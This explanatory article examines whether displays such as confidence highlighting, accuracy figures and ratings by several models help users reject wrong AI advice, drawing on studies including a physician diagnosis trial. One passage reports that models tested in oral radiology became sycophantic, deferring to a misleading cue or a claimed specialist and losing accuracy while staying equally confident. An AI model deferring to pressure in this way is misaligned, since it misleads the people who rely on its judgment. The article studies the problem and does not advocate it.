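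In the jar task, none of the interventions significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. Participants couldn't count the hidden beans, so extra care gave them little new information. People who had to complete the calculation themselves moved towards the AI's estimate less often than the control group, both when the advice was bad (57% compared with 85%) and when it was good (67% compared with 91%). The ratio of the time they spent on the advice to the time they spent on their first answer was nearly twice the control group's.

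Highlighting did vary from answer to answer, so its poor results need a different explanation. The colours were based on word probabilities, which reflect how predictable the wording was. A word in a correct sentence can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, and a false sentence can be made up entirely of high-probability words. Participants saw the definitions of the colours but didn't know that the colours came from word probabilities. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than advice without highlighting.

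What a signal measures matters more than its form, and highlighting based on other measures may be more useful. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which highlighting code likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster. In another study, highlighting each part of an answer according to its factuality made the answer easier to validate.

Participants were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they decided correctly, so feeling surer after reading an AI's answer is not a sign that the decision was sound.

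### Ratings by other models

A signal can also come from other models rating the answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had completed AI training.

The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light.

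According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a registry site, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%. The three models came from different companies, but one of them had also given the recommendation.

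Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. In an earlier trial by the same researchers, wrong advice had lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points overall, so the signals may have prevented a substantial part of that harm. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants.

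This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that a display can improve decisions, because the researchers randomly assigned the groups and graded the physicians' own diagnoses. But the interval includes a benefit too small to matter much. The summary result also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it shows a net gain but not whether the ratings made physicians reject some good recommendations.

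The trial also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's test accuracy from that of the rating, because everyone in the second group saw both. The accuracy figure was the same for all six cases, so it could only change how much physicians trusted the model overall, while the rating could direct their attention to particular cases. Researchers would need four groups that saw neither signal, the accuracy figure alone, the rating alone, or both.

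The errors in the trial may have been unusually easy for the raters to find. The researchers planted them in the recommendations, so they weren't necessarily mistakes that GPT-5.1 would make itself. When a model makes its own mistake, whatever caused it may also distort the model's rating of the answer. Ratings could then be less useful for natural errors than for planted ones.

Adding models from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of wrong answers. If they do so independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same ones, all three will miss 20%, and the second and third raters add nothing. The user sees a reassuring rating in either case.

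Models do share errors. All four chatbots in the first car wash test recommended walking, so a panel of them might well have approved that answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on cases with a misleading cue towards a particular wrong diagnosis, and all five became less accurate. When the prompt also claimed that a specialist supported that diagnosis, the models' combined accuracy fell to 35.5%. Their stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers.

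The size of the drop varied considerably between models, so a panel might still have disagreed on some of these cases. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially when all the raters have read the same misleading information.

### Signals about one answer and signals about the model

The displays differ in how much they can reveal about the answer on the screen.

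| Display | Differs between answers? | Information about this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | No | None |
| The model's accuracy on a test | No | Only how often the model is right on such questions |
| Highlighted improbable words | Yes | How predictable the wording was |
| Confidence label or percentage | Yes | Depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Rating by several models | Yes | Whether the raters see a problem, unless they share the error |
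| Sources | Yes | Whatever the user finds by opening them |

A test score can help someone who expects far too much or too little from a model, but it raises or lowers trust in right and wrong answers alike. The verification button in the experiment with false health claims instead prompts users to check a specific answer. A disclaimer can do the same, but only for users who act on it.

Users also need to know what to do when a signal flags an answer, because rejecting the answer isn't always the best response. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a rating flags 30. Half of the flagged answers are right, compared with 65 of the other 70. The user could answer 40% of the flagged questions correctly without help, or 90% after looking them up.

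| What the user does with flagged answers | Right answers in total |
|---|---|
| Accepts them | 65 + 15 = 80 |
| Rejects them and answers alone | 65 + 12 = 77 |
| Looks them up | 65 + 27 = 92 |

The rating is informative, since half of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with one in 14 of the others. But a user who treats a flag as proof of an error gets fewer answers right than one who ignores it. Unless the user is better than the model at the flagged questions, a flag is a reason to look for outside evidence.

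The rating also reduces checking from 100 answers to 30, but it leaves five errors unflagged. If a single error could be serious, as with a drug dose, the user has to check the unflagged answers too.
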